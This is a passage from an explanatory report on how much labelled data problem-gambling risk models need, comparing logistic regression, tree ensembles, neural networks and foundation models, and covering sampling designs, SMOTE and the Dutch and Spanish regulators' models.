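A decision tree splits customers into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they deposited more than five times last week. Each split divides the positive cases further. If a tree starts with 100 positive cases, five rounds of splitting produce 32 groups with an average of about three each, too few to estimate each group's risk.

A random forest reduces this problem by combining the predictions of hundreds of trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training data and considers only a random selection of predictors at each split, so the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

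Boosted trees are usually smaller and grow in sequence. Each new tree is trained to predict the errors of the earlier ones. This method finds subtle patterns, but some of those errors are due to chance, and a model that keeps adding trees will start to fit them. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular implementations.

A neural network passes the predictors through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. With 20 predictors, one layer of 20 units and a single output, a network has 441 weights. Deep networks have many layers and may have millions of weights.

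### How much more data they need

*Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) reports an early simulation based on records of patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury. The researchers copied each record 6 to 20 times to build large artificial populations, generated new outcomes, and trained several kinds of model on growing samples. Logistic regression became stable at 20 to 50 positive cases per predictor, while random forests and neural networks were still unstable at more than 200.

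That comparison is somewhat unfair to random forests. One of the two stability tests required a model's AUC on its training data to exceed its AUC on new patients by less than 0.01. A random forest can come close to memorising its training data, so the gap may stay large even when the forest predicts well. The forests did about as well as logistic regression on new patients.

Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, measured only performance on people outside the training data. They used 16 health datasets with 70,000 to 1,000,000 records each, eight of them artificially expanded from smaller real ones. For each type of model, they found the smallest sample that brought the AUC within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset. They also published equations that predict this size from properties of the data, including the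 base rate.

The next table applies those equations to the operator. It assumes that about two-thirds of the 20 predictors are useful in a logistic regression and that half are continuous. The last column applies if XGBoost, given unlimited data, would beat logistic regression by at least 0.05 in AUC.

| Model | Median of the 16 datasets | The dataset with a base rate of 2.1% | Operator, mostly simple patterns | Operator, strongly nonlinear patterns |
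|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 2,555 | 2,130 | Not in the equation |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 15,381 | 13,100 | 160,700 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 18,239 | 32,600 | 100,700 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 14,085 | 8,900 | 91,100 |

These are numbers of people, so 32,600 means about 650 positive cases. The equations are rough because they rest on 16 datasets, only one of which had a base rate near 2%. The figure for logistic regression looks too low, since the earlier estimates for the operator were that an AUC within 0.02 of the best possible takes about 5,000 people. The network's figure is also doubtful because its equation fits the data worst. Silvey and Liu also left the flexible models at their default settings, and tuning them might reduce the number of people needed.

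The operator can probably ignore the last column. Only three of the 16 datasets were that nonlinear, and the gambling studies described earlier show no sign of a large gap, since logistic regression performed best in one and boosted trees in another.

Silvey and Liu also express their results as positive cases per predictor. The averages are 11 for logistic regression, 205 for XGBoost, 231 for random forests and 342 for neural networks. A few datasets with common outcomes and complicated patterns pull these averages up. Taken literally, the XGBoost average would require the operator to have 4,100 positive cases, more than six times what the equation gives. In the three datasets with base rates below 10%, XGBoost needed 35 to 67 positive cases per predictor and logistic regression needed 5 to 15. The flexible models needed two to seven times as many people as logistic regression in those datasets.

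A model that needs more data to reach its best performance may still outperform other models with less data. XGBoost had the highest AUC, or tied for it, in 14 of the 16 full datasets. But its average lead over logistic regression was only 0.028, so an operator that stops collecting data when XGBoost's AUC is still 0.02 below its best gives up most of that lead.

### When flexibility pays for itself

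Silvey and Liu measured only how well models rank people. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) examined how accurately models estimate risks. The researchers used records of 217,216 patients admitted with acute coronary syndrome, 6.3% of whom died in hospital. They fitted a model to the records, treated its predictions as each patient's true risk, and generated new outcomes from those risks. They could then train other models on samples of the data and compare the predicted risks with the true ones.

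The table shows the typical error of the predicted risks, in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure is for logistic regression and the second for boosted trees.

| People | Positive cases | True risks follow a logistic regression | True risks follow boosted trees | True risks depend on pairs of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 75 | 1.56 / 2.81 | 2.38 / 2.37 | 2.83 / 3.06 |
| 4,225 | 266 | 0.80 / 2.06 | 1.93 / 1.49 | 2.46 / 2.46 |
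| 15,105 | 951 | 0.41 / 1.76 | 1.79 / 1.01 | 2.35 / 2.15 |

With 75 positive cases, logistic regression did as well as boosting even when boosted trees had generated the true risks. Logistic regression assumed the wrong functional form, but boosting had too little data to learn the right one. When the true risks depended on interactions between pairs of predictors, boosting matched logistic regression at 266 positive cases and was only slightly better at 951. These models used ten predictors and the operator has twenty, so its 100 positive cases are probably too few for boosting to outperform logistic regression.

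Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues chose their sample sizes with a formula for logistic regression that targets a given average error. Boosting needed about 2 to 3.5 times as many people to meet the same targets in this dataset, even when boosted trees had generated the risks. In a second dataset, of heart failure patients with a base rate of 11.3%, boosting met two of the three targets without any increase. The formula already allowed for 44 parameters in that dataset, because the logistic regression there used curves.

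Random forests missed the target in the first dataset even with more than 12 times the recommended sample, partly because the outcome was rare. The software set each patient's risk to the share of trees that voted for death. Only 6% of patients died, so most trees voted for survival almost every time, and most of the predicted risks were zero. Some other software averages the proportion of positive cases in each tree's final groups, which should avoid many of the zeros. An operator that wants to use a forest's predicted risks, and not just its ranking, should check which method its software uses.

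### Five to ten times as much data

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 sample-size estimates for each of three medical prediction problems, which had base rates of 6.3%, 11% and 25% and between 10 and 44 predictors. Machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as much data as logistic regression on average, with estimates ranging from 2,000 people to tens of thousands.

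Multiplying the operator's 10,200 people by that factor gives 51,000 to 102,000 people, including 1,020 to 2,040 positive cases. By comparison, Auer and Griffiths trained their 2022 random forest on about 200 positive cases.

The factor is not independent evidence, because the machine-learning estimates came largely from the studies by van der Ploeg, Silvey and Kalaycıoğlu and their colleagues. Those estimates also mix different targets, such as ranking cases well and predicting risks accurately. The comparison illustrates how much a sample-size estimate can depend on the method, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues say they did not intend it to justify a specific number.

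Even the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 people in the first problem. Different targets explain only part of this range. Shamsutdinova and colleagues' program, pmsims, finds the sample size at which 80% of simulated models meet a chosen target. For a calibration slope of at least 0.9 in the first problem, pmsims gives 3,510 people and another program, samplesizedev, gives 940.

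The operator could use pmsims for boosted trees by supplying its own code for the model. The program works like the simulations described earlier but concentrates on sample sizes near the one likely to be needed. However, the reference model would have to include any thresholds and interactions, which are what the analysts hope the boosted trees will discover.

### A calculator that gives much smaller numbers

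In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that regression formulas greatly overestimate how much data random forests and boosted trees need. They trained models on samples of many sizes from 13 large health datasets and built a calculator from the results. In a set of Canadian covid-19 records, where the rarer outcome made up about 1.5% of cases, LightGBM needed 670 people to meet their target, compared with the 19,168 given by the regression formula.

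The two sample sizes are based on different targets. The 670 people gave an 80% chance of reaching 85% of the AUC that LightGBM achieved with the full data. If the operator's best possible AUC is 0.75, 85% of that is 0.64, the same AUC that deposits alone would give in the earlier power calculation. The regression formula aims for a calibration slope of 0.9, whereas the calculator does not account for calibration. A sample of 670 people would also include only about ten with the rarer outcome. The comparison therefore does not support Mitsakakis and colleagues' argument that the regression formula should not be used to set a minimum.

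The calculator is also imprecise. On datasets not used to develop it, its estimates at this target were typically off by a factor of 1.6 for random forests, 3.2 for LightGBM and 5.2 for XGBoost.

The equations of Silvey and Liu give a sample size of at most about 380,000, because they apply the multiplier for strongly nonlinear data only once. Mitsakakis and colleagues criticise the equations, saying they produce absurd results, including a random forest that would need more than $10^{52}$ people. Those figures fit a calculation that applied the multiplier once for every point of difference in AUC.

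### Drawing a learning curve

There is no standard formula for many machine-learning methods, so researchers typically have to rely on simulations or learning curves, according to Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*. A learning curve uses the operator's own data and works for any type of model:

1. Label a pilot sample.
2. Draw random subsets of several sizes, train the model on each, and measure its AUC on people outside the subset. Repeat this many times at each size and average the results.
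3. Fit a curve to the averages.
4. Extend the curve to find the sample size that would reach the target.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples of the pilot and report the range of answers. Copies of the same person must stay together, either in training or in testing.

The usual curve is a power law:

$$\text{AUC}(n) = c - a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the training set, $c$ is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited data, and $a$ and $b$ describe how far below the ceiling it starts and how fast it climbs. Solving for $n$ gives

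$$n = \left(\frac{a}{c - \text{target}}\right)^{1/b}$$

Suppose the operator has a pilot of 5,000 customers with 100 positive cases, and boosted trees reach an average AUC of 0.660 with 1,000 people, 0.690 with 2,000 and 0.711 with 4,000. The first doubling adds 0.030 and the second adds 0.021, or 70% as much. If every further doubling adds 70% as much as the one before, the remaining gains sum to 0.049 and the AUC approaches a ceiling of 0.760. Reaching 0.74 would then take about 22,800 people, including 456 positive cases.

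This answer is very fragile. The next table changes only the last of the three measurements, by 0.005 in either direction.

| AUC measured with 4,000 people | Estimated ceiling | People needed for an AUC of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.706 | 0.724 | Impossible |
| 0.711 | 0.760 | 22,800 |
| 0.716 | 0.885 | 8,400 |

An AUC measured on 100 positive cases has a margin of error of about 0.05, ten times the change in the table. Some of that error only moves all three points up or down together, but a very small error in the curve's bend is enough to ruin the forecast. Repeating step 2 more times does not solve this, because every subset comes from the same 100 positive cases.

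It helps to take the ceiling from similar studies instead of estimating it. If the operator fixes it at 0.76 and draws the curve through the first and last points, the estimates range from about 15,100 to 37,400 people, which is still wide but usable for a budget. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that extrapolation has varied in accuracy, and that adding similar data from elsewhere has improved it.

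A small pilot can also stop short of the sample size at which performance starts to improve. In one intensive care dataset that Mitsakakis and colleagues used, the AUC rose little until the sample reached about 10,000 records. A pilot of 5,000 would have suggested that more data would not help. Silvey and Liu also found that the power law fitted poorly in some datasets, usually those that needed the largest samples, and used a logarithmic curve for them.

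*Lessons and tips for designing a machine learning study using EHR data*, a guide to research with medical records, calls the need for substantial preliminary data the main downside of learning curves. This is a serious drawback for a rare harm, because the pilot can need as much data as an ordinary study. An operator that already plans to collect labels in stages can redraw the curve after each batch and avoid extrapolating far.

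The average learning curve also hides variation between training sets. *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, a tutorial on predicting which malaria infections will clear slowly, gives a minimum of 835 patients. At that size, the error rate averaged 16.6% but ranged from 12.4% to 22.7% across training sets. An operator that needs accurate risk estimates should draw a second curve for the calibration slope.

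### Why counting parameters fails for deep networks

Parameter count is a poor measure of how much data a deep network needs. Ghaharian and colleagues' advice to size a benchmark for the most complex models is still reasonable for models trained from scratch.

Counting parameters works as a guide to sample size for ordinary logistic regression because fitting can set each coefficient to whatever suits the training data. Developers of neural networks restrict that freedom by penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, or by stopping training early (both are forms of regularisation). Two networks with the same number of weights may therefore need very different amounts of data.

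Pretraining reduces the need for labelled data even more. A developer first trains a network on a large amount of unlabelled text, from which it learns grammar and the meanings of words, then trains it further on a small labelled set. In this second stage, called fine-tuning, the network only has to learn how to use what it already represents. The basic version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 110 million parameters, so the rule of ten would require 1.1 billion positive cases.

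Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, collected posts from a German gambling forum and labelled 486 of them by hand, using the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder and a questionnaire on mistaken beliefs about gambling. They found signs of problem gambling in 138 posts and none in the other 348. They then fine-tuned a German version of BERT and compared it with a support vector machine, an older method that looks for the best boundary between two groups. The support vector machine used only word counts.

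The main performance measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the five parts of the data, each used in turn as the test set. The last column is calculated for comparison.

| Problem posts / other posts | BERT | Support vector machine | Flagging every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 / 69 | 0.60 (0.31) | 0.55 (0.07) | 0.67 |
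| 92 / 92 | 0.49 (0.34) | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.67 |
| 138 / 138 | 0.70 (0.19) | 0.61 (0.07) | 0.67 |
| 138 / 348 | 0.70 (0.22) | 0.43 (0.06) | 0.44 |

The last row is good evidence that pretraining helps. BERT clearly beat the simpler model, even though there were barely enough positive cases for a logistic regression with 14 parameters. The other rows are less impressive, and their large standard deviations cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that BERT works reliably on small datasets. Each test set contained only about 28 problem posts.

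The paper's summary reports a precision of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.71, but these come from two different versions of the model. The version with 0.95 precision used synthetic examples and caught only 59% of the problem posts. The version with the 0.71 F1 score had a precision of 0.61.

This experiment provides little evidence about ranking customers. The model classifies posts, not people, and Smith and colleagues report neither an AUC nor any measure of calibration. Problem posts also made up 28% of the labelled set. If they made up 2%, the precision of the model in the last row would fall from 69% to roughly 10%.

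Pretraining does not guarantee an advantage either. In *Sample Size in Natural Language Processing within Healthcare Research* (2023), Chaturvedi, Shamsutdinova and colleagues trained BERT and eight simpler methods to recognise from hospital notes whether a patient had high blood pressure or diabetes. They varied the number of documents from 200 to 5,000 and the share of positive cases from 1% to 50%. Their main results cover 50 combinations of the two, all with at least 10% positive cases, and BERT did not have the highest AUC in any of them.

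### Models pretrained on tables

An operator's account records are tables of numbers rather than text, and tabular foundation models apply pretraining to this kind of data. Their developers train a large network on millions of simulated tables, so it learns how predictors and outcomes tend to be related. The user then gives the network the labelled records as a prompt, and it estimates each new person's risk without further fitting.

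In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) compared three tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression designed for small numbers of positive cases. He used simulated patients, so he knew each one's true risk, and he registered the protocol in October 2026 before the main run. The main scenarios had eight predictors, base rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and training sets of 200 to 3,000 people.

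He counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was close to the true average and its calibration slope and intercept were each within 0.1 of their ideal values. The table shows how often models trained on 3,000 people met these criteria.

| Base rate | Positive cases | Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
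| 10% | 300 | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 900 | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

At a base rate of 3%, sampling error causes some of the failures regardless of the type of model. The average predicted risk had to be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate, but in about a third of random samples of 3,000 people, the observed base rate differs from the true rate by more than that. A model cannot learn how common a harm is in this population by pretraining on other tables.

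TabICLv2 did badly largely because of a default adjustment that makes its predictions more extreme. At a 3% base rate with 3,000 people, its average predicted risk was about a fifth too low. At a 10% base rate, turning the adjustment off raised its pass rate from 8–13% to 62–71% without changing the number of parameters.

The foundation models had their clearest advantage with 200 people and a base rate of 3%, or about six positive cases. Logistic regression was severely overconfident in that setting, with a typical slope of 0.53 in the simplest scenario, and all three foundation models came closer to the ideal slope. Ebrahim measured calibration, not ranking, but the early clinical studies he cites are more favourable on ranking. In those studies, TabPFN ranked patients at least as well as logistic regression and boosted trees.

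The operator has 20 parameters, not eight, so a second part of the study is more relevant. Ebrahim drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with 4 to 30 predictors, base rates of 2% to 40% and up to 4,000 people. Each foundation model had a clearly smaller calibration error than logistic regression in 25% to 38% of the scenarios it ran on, mostly those with small samples and many predictors. None had a clearly larger error in any scenario. The operator should therefore try a tabular foundation model alongside penalised logistic regression when it has its first 100 positive cases. If it needs accurate risk estimates, it should keep collecting labels whichever model does better.

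## Finding more positive cases without labelling everyone

At a 2% base rate, the operator has to collect about 50 questionnaires for each problem gambler, and 10,200 for the 204 cases that its logistic regression needs. Most of the money is spent surveying customers who add very little to the model. Most ways of spending less on them change the share of positive cases in the data, which the analysts then have to correct for.

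### Sampling cases and controls separately

In a case-control study, researchers collect positive cases wherever they can find them and compare them with a limited sample of controls, people without the outcome. Extra controls soon stop helping, according to the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference between two groups.

| Controls per case | Standard error compared with unlimited controls |
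|---|---|
| 1 | 41% larger |
| 2 | 22% larger |
| 4 | 12% larger |
| 9 | 5% larger |
| 49 (a random sample at a 2% base rate) | 1% larger |

Going from one control per case to four cuts the standard error by 21%. Going from four to 49 cuts it by only another 10%, so researchers seldom collect more than about four.

These figures assume weak predictors, and controls add somewhat more precision when the predictors are strong. At the operator's expected AUC of 0.75 and with the same bell curves as before, a sample of about 1,400 people (280 cases and 1,120 controls) would give coefficients roughly as precise as a random sample of 10,200 people that included 204 cases.

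Researchers can only sample cases separately if they already know who the cases are. The design works well for a clinic with a list of patients, or when labels are easy to get and the other data are hard to collect. The operator instead has plenty of account data and hardly any labels.

Czernecka, Wirkus and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics and prediction of risky gambling behaviour study*, describe a plan to compare 300 online sports bettors who had gambling disorder with 300 who did not. They expected the disorder to be rare, since surveys had put its prevalence in Germany at 0.5%. To find enough cases, they first invited customers flagged by the betting company Tipico's risk-detection algorithm, and then customers it had not flagged.

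The researchers sent 6,568 invitations and received 607 complete answers, 311 from flagged customers and 296 from the rest. Only 137 people met at least four of the diagnostic criteria, the threshold for gambling disorder. Even if all 137 had been flagged, more than half of the flagged participants would not have been cases. The study had less than half the planned number of cases, but its 470 controls, or 3.4 per case, partly made up for this. The standard error of a difference between the groups is about 19% larger than in the planned study.

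### Restoring the true risks

A model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls learns that half of all people have the outcome, so its predicted risks are far too high for the real population. For logistic regression, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a simple correction. Sampling cases more heavily than controls multiplies everyone's odds of being a case by the same factor, whatever their account looks like. In the log-odds, that factor becomes a constant, so it affects the intercept $b_0$ and leaves the other coefficients alone. With $p$ as the base rate again and $s$ as the share of cases in the training sample, the corrected intercept is

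$$b_0 - \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

For a balanced sample and a base rate of 2%, the expression inside the brackets equals 49. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing these odds by 49 gives 0.082 to 1, or a risk of about 7.5%.

The correction needs a base rate from outside the sample, because the researchers chose the share of cases in it. With the lowest and highest estimates for people who gamble, 0.9% and 4.0%, a score of 80% would mean a risk of 3.5% or 14.3%. Customers rank in the same order either way, so an operator that only contacts the highest-scoring customers can skip the correction.

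The formula also assumes that the two groups differ only in how heavily the researchers sampled them. This assumption is easy to violate. In *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion*, Percy, Franca and colleagues compared customers who had excluded themselves with a control group of regular players. The self-excluders had stopped gambling on various dates, while the records for the controls all ran to November 2010. Models that used the date of the last login, the total number of gambling days and similar variables were 95% to 98% accurate, because these variables revealed which group a player came from. Those models would have been useless for live accounts. Percy and colleagues noticed the problem and removed the variables.

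### Labelling in two phases

An operator with no list of cases can still choose whom to ask by using an easily computed score, such as an existing risk flag or the number of deposits last month. Analysts first score every customer, then send the questionnaire to a sample that overrepresents high scorers.

Suppose the operator has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are problem gamblers. It ranks all customers by an easily computed score, and the highest-scoring tenth contains 600 of the problem gamblers, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71. The operator labels 2,500 people from that tenth and 2,500 from the rest.

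| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Problem gamblers | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Customers labelled | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Positive cases found, on average | 150 | 39 | 189 |
| Customers each labelled person represents | 4 | 36 | |

A random sample of 5,000 would have contained 100 positive cases, so the two-phase sample contains nearly twice as many. To estimate the total for the whole customer base, the analysts weight each person by the last row. The 150 high-scoring cases represent 600 problem gamblers and the 39 low-scoring ones represent about 1,400, which gives the true total of 2,000.

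Suppose the operator tests a new detector that catches 80% of the high-scoring problem gamblers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. Its true sensitivity is 52%. The unweighted estimate from the sample would be 72%, because high-scoring cases are over-represented.

If the operator had used all 5,000 labels on high scorers, it would have found about 300 positive cases and measured a sensitivity of 80%. Weighting could not have corrected this estimate, because the sample would have included none of the other 90,000 customers. Those customers included 70% of the problem gamblers, whom the existing score misses and a new detector should find. Czernecka and colleagues avoided this problem by also inviting unflagged customers.

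Finding more cases does not always make the measurements more precise. In the example, the weighted estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for a random sample with only 100 cases. The weighted estimate depends mostly on the 39 low-scoring cases, each of which counts nine times as much as a high-scoring one. Even the best split, with about 17% of the labels going to high-scoring examples, would reduce the margin only to 9.5 points. A much more accurate initial score would help more, but an operator that had one would have less need for a new detector.

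Oversampling people with high screening scores helps more with training. If the model includes the score as a predictor and has roughly the right form, analysts can fit it without weights, because selecting people by a predictor does not change the risk among people with the same predictor values. Labelling equal numbers of high and low scorers would then yield 204 cases from about 5,400 labels instead of 10,200. It therefore makes sense to oversample high scorers for the training set and draw the test set at random.

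A study can also run out of high scorers. In the German study, 9.2% of the invited customers gave complete answers. At that rate, inviting all 10,000 high scorers would produce 920 complete questionnaires and about 55 positive cases. Czernecka and colleagues had to add two more cities to their study because too few flagged customers took part.

### Rebalancing the data already collected

Some analysts try to solve the shortage after the labelling is over. They can discard most of the negative cases (undersampling), copy the positive cases many times (oversampling), or invent new positive cases. A popular program for inventing them, SMOTE, works in three steps:

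1. Pick a real positive case.
2. Pick another positive case with similar predictor values.
3. Create an artificial case at a random point between the two.

Discarding negative cases or duplicating positive ones adds no information about problem gamblers. If the operator has 100 positive and 4,900 negative cases and discards 4,800 of the negative ones, the standard error of a difference between the groups rises by 40%. If it instead includes each positive case 49 times, statistical software will treat them as 4,900 separate people and calculate a standard error one-fifth of the correct size.

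Percy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that balanced training data "are necessary for creating effective models". Fewer than 1% of the gamblers in their data had excluded themselves. They started with 604 self-excluders but dropped most of them, mostly because their records were too short for the chosen variables. That left 176 self-excluders, about five for each of the 33 variables, and 669 controls. They trained four kinds of model on these 845 people, then trained them again after using SMOTE to make the groups about equal in size.

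| Model | Sensitivity before and after | Specificity before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15% / 70% | 97% / 74% | 0.71 / 0.80 |
| Bayesian network | 31% / 77% | 90% / 94% | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| Neural network | 10% / 73% | 98% / 80% | 0.70 / 0.85 |
| Random forest | 21% / 87% | 95% / 87% | 0.79 / 0.94 |

The low sensitivities before SMOTE come mainly from the threshold. When cases make up a fifth of the data, a model that flags only people with a predicted risk above 50% will flag few people, and lowering the threshold would fix this. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, the original random forest, with an AUC of 0.79, could have reached a sensitivity and a specificity of about 72% each without rebalancing.

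The rise in AUC is harder to explain, since AUC does not depend on the threshold or the share of positive cases. The most likely reason is that the test data also contained artificial cases. The published accuracies match the sensitivities and specificities only if the models were tested on about 616 self-excluders and 669 controls. There were only 176 real self-excluders, so 440 of the 616, or 71%, must have been artificial. This suggests that Percy and colleagues ran SMOTE before dividing the data. If so, many artificial test cases lay between two real cases in the training data. A random forest is good at classifying such near-copies, but there will be none among new customers.

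The headline result, a 35-percentage-point improvement in accuracy over a simple baseline, has the same weakness. On the balanced data, the random forest was 87% accurate, while flagging nobody would have been 52% accurate. On the real people, the random forest was 80% accurate, while flagging nobody was 79% accurate. Even if the forest had a sensitivity and specificity of 87%, its precision would be only about 6% in a population where 1% exclude themselves.

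Later simulations, however, found that rebalancing the classes can make risk estimates less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression. All three made the models greatly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and none improved the AUC. Rebalancing brought sensitivity and specificity closer together, but so did moving the classification threshold. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero et al., 2024) extended the simulations to machine-learning methods. In every scenario, models without rebalancing were at least as well calibrated as models with it, and recalibrating the rebalanced models did not always fix their calibration.

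The intercept correction can repair a logistic regression after random undersampling, because random undersampling is case-control sampling from existing records. The correction is less reliable after SMOTE, which adds synthetic cases between real ones. These synthetic cases are less spread out than real cases, so the other coefficients change as well as the intercept.

Undersampling is reasonable when an operator has millions of negative cases and wants to save computing time, as long as it keeps several negatives for each positive and corrects the model's intercept. Otherwise the operator should train on the data as they are and choose a suitable threshold. Analysts who rebalance should rebalance only the training data and test on real people at the real base rate.

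### Learning from a surrogate outcome

A surrogate outcome is an event that tends to accompany the harm and is easier to record, such as self-exclusion in the case of problem gambling. Percy and colleagues cite one study in which 76% of self-excluders were problem or pathological gamblers and another in which two-thirds were.

If the self-excluders who are not problem gamblers gamble like ordinary customers, they shrink every measured difference between self-excluders and other customers by the same proportion. The number of cases needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so 100 self-excluders are as useful as about 58 confirmed problem gamblers if 76% of them are problem gamblers, or 44 if two-thirds are. Using self-exclusions therefore makes sense for an operator that has thousands of them and pays for every PGSI score. However, if problem gamblers who exclude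 themselves behave differently from those who never do, the results will be biased, and more data will not correct that.

As a sensible compromise, the operator can train a model with all 20 parameters on self-exclusion, then use its score as the only predictor in a small logistic regression trained on PGSI labels. This regression has one coefficient besides the intercept, so the overfitting formula gives a minimum of only about 510 people if the score reaches an AUC of 0.75. The operator would still need the 3,010 people calculated earlier to estimate the average risk. The AUC may well be lower than 0.75, because the model learned to predict self-exclusion, and the operator needs the PGSI labels to measure the difference.

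Sándor and Bakó (2024) use no recorded outcomes in *Unmasking Risky Habits*. They label problem gamblers with an unsupervised method, which looks for patterns in behaviour without data on who has been harmed, and then train a model to predict those labels. This can provide as many positive cases as the operator has unusual customers. But predicting the labels well only shows that the model can reproduce the grouping. Someone still has to check against questionnaires or diagnoses whether the people in the group have a gambling problem.

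### Why synthetic records cannot replace missing cases

Programs more elaborate than SMOTE learn the statistical patterns in a dataset and use them to generate entirely artificial customers. An operator could turn 100 positive cases into 10,000 with such a program but would learn almost nothing more about problem gamblers.

Take the simplest possible generator, which estimates the average deposit of problem gamblers from $n$ real cases and then produces $m$ synthetic ones around that average. If deposits have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of the synthetic cases differs from the true average with a variance of

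$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Generating more records can make the second term arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce the first term, which comes from the real cases. With 100 real cases, the standard error of the real average is $0.1\sigma$. The average of 10,000 synthetic cases has a slightly larger standard error of $0.1005\sigma$.

The problem is worse for unusual cases. If 1% of problem gamblers show some distinctive pattern, perhaps very small bets placed all night, a sample of 100 real cases has a 37% chance of including none with that pattern. A generator trained on a sample without the pattern cannot learn it.

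A generator of synthetic records can help if it adds information that the operator's own data lacks, for example because its developers trained it on another operator's customers. The operator still needs real cases of its own to check that this information applies. Synthetic records can also let companies share data without revealing individual accounts. They should not be in the test set, because the test would then measure how well the detector recognises the generator's output.

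### Pooling data across operators

The most straightforward way to get more real cases is for operators to pool their labelled data. Ten operators that each label 1,020 customers would together have the 10,200 people and 204 positive cases that one of them needs for training. A shared benchmark like the one Ghaharian and colleagues propose could let them share the work of labelling a test set. Many gamblers have accounts with several companies, so analysts must find duplicates before they split the data. A model trained on the pooled data may also fit some operators better than others.

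Regulators are better placed than companies to arrange this, and those in the Netherlands and Spain have begun to. The Netherlands Gambling Authority published the Dutch model on its website on 18 August 2026 for anyone to use. Charles de Leau, a doctoral candidate, developed it with two professors at the University of Amsterdam. Their data included every bet placed at 13 Dutch online casinos from 30 July 2023 to 30 July 2025, which they obtained under a law that requires casinos to provide data for independent research. The regulator can use the model to calculate its own risk scores and compare them with the casinos' scores.

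The university's announcement doesn't define a positive case or give the number of them, and both matter more than the number of bets. Two years of bets describe each player's behaviour in detail, but a player with 50,000 recorded bets is still only one case, positive or negative. The researchers could have had thousands of positive cases if they used self-exclusion as the label, but far fewer if they used questionnaires or diagnoses. An earlier study published by the Netherlands Gambling Authority rejected self-exclusion as its preferred measure of risk.

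Spain's gambling regulator, the Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego (DGOJ), already receives betting data from every licensed operator, so it needed only labels. Under an agreement published in DGOJ's *Resolución de 26 de julio de 2023* (2023), a federation of rehabilitated gamblers called FEJAR would ask people treated for a gambling disorder who had held an online account to let the regulator use their betting data. The regulator would match their names to accounts and train a model to recognise similar behaviour. It offered FEJAR up to €100,000 for collecting the consents. The official gazette, BOE (2023), had published another agreement with the same research plan a week earlier, so FEJAR may not have been the only source of cases.

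This is case-control sampling, with controls drawn from a national list of accounts. Some controls would be untreated problem gamblers, but at a base rate of around 2% they would hardly affect the comparison. A bigger concern is that people who reach treatment and agree to share their data have probably had more severe problems than most of those who score 8 or more on the PGSI, so a model trained on them may miss milder cases. The analysts would also have to use bets from before treatment began, or the model might learn to recognise people who had stopped gambling.

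The DGOJ opened a first consultation on the resulting proposal in August 2025 with its *Anuncio de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego* (2025), and respondents commented on the model's costs and accuracy. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm* that the regulator asked for comments again after a data protection review. The second consultation ran from 13 to 22 October 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation* that every nationally licensed online operator would have to run the test in the first seven days of each month, using the previous 183 days of account activity.

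The 2023 agreement predates the collection of consents, so it does not give the number of people who consented. To estimate roughly how much data such a model needs, suppose it were a logistic regression with one coefficient for each of its 48 variables, and that the operator's AUC and base rate applied. The overfitting formula would require about 24,500 randomly sampled people, including 490 positive cases. With four controls per case, it would require about 680 treated gamblers, and FEJAR's grant would come to less than €150 per gambler.

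## Why a bigger sample does not cure an unrepresentative one

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that the operator samples its customers at random, but gambling researchers seldom get a random sample. A Harvard group pioneered the study of players' account records with data from bwin, a European betting site. Some of bwin's users also answered a three-question gambling screen. Deng, Lesch and Clark (2019), in *Applying Data Science to Behavioural Analysis of Online Gambling*, point out that only 2.2% of users submitted a score, which raises doubts about whether they represent the rest.

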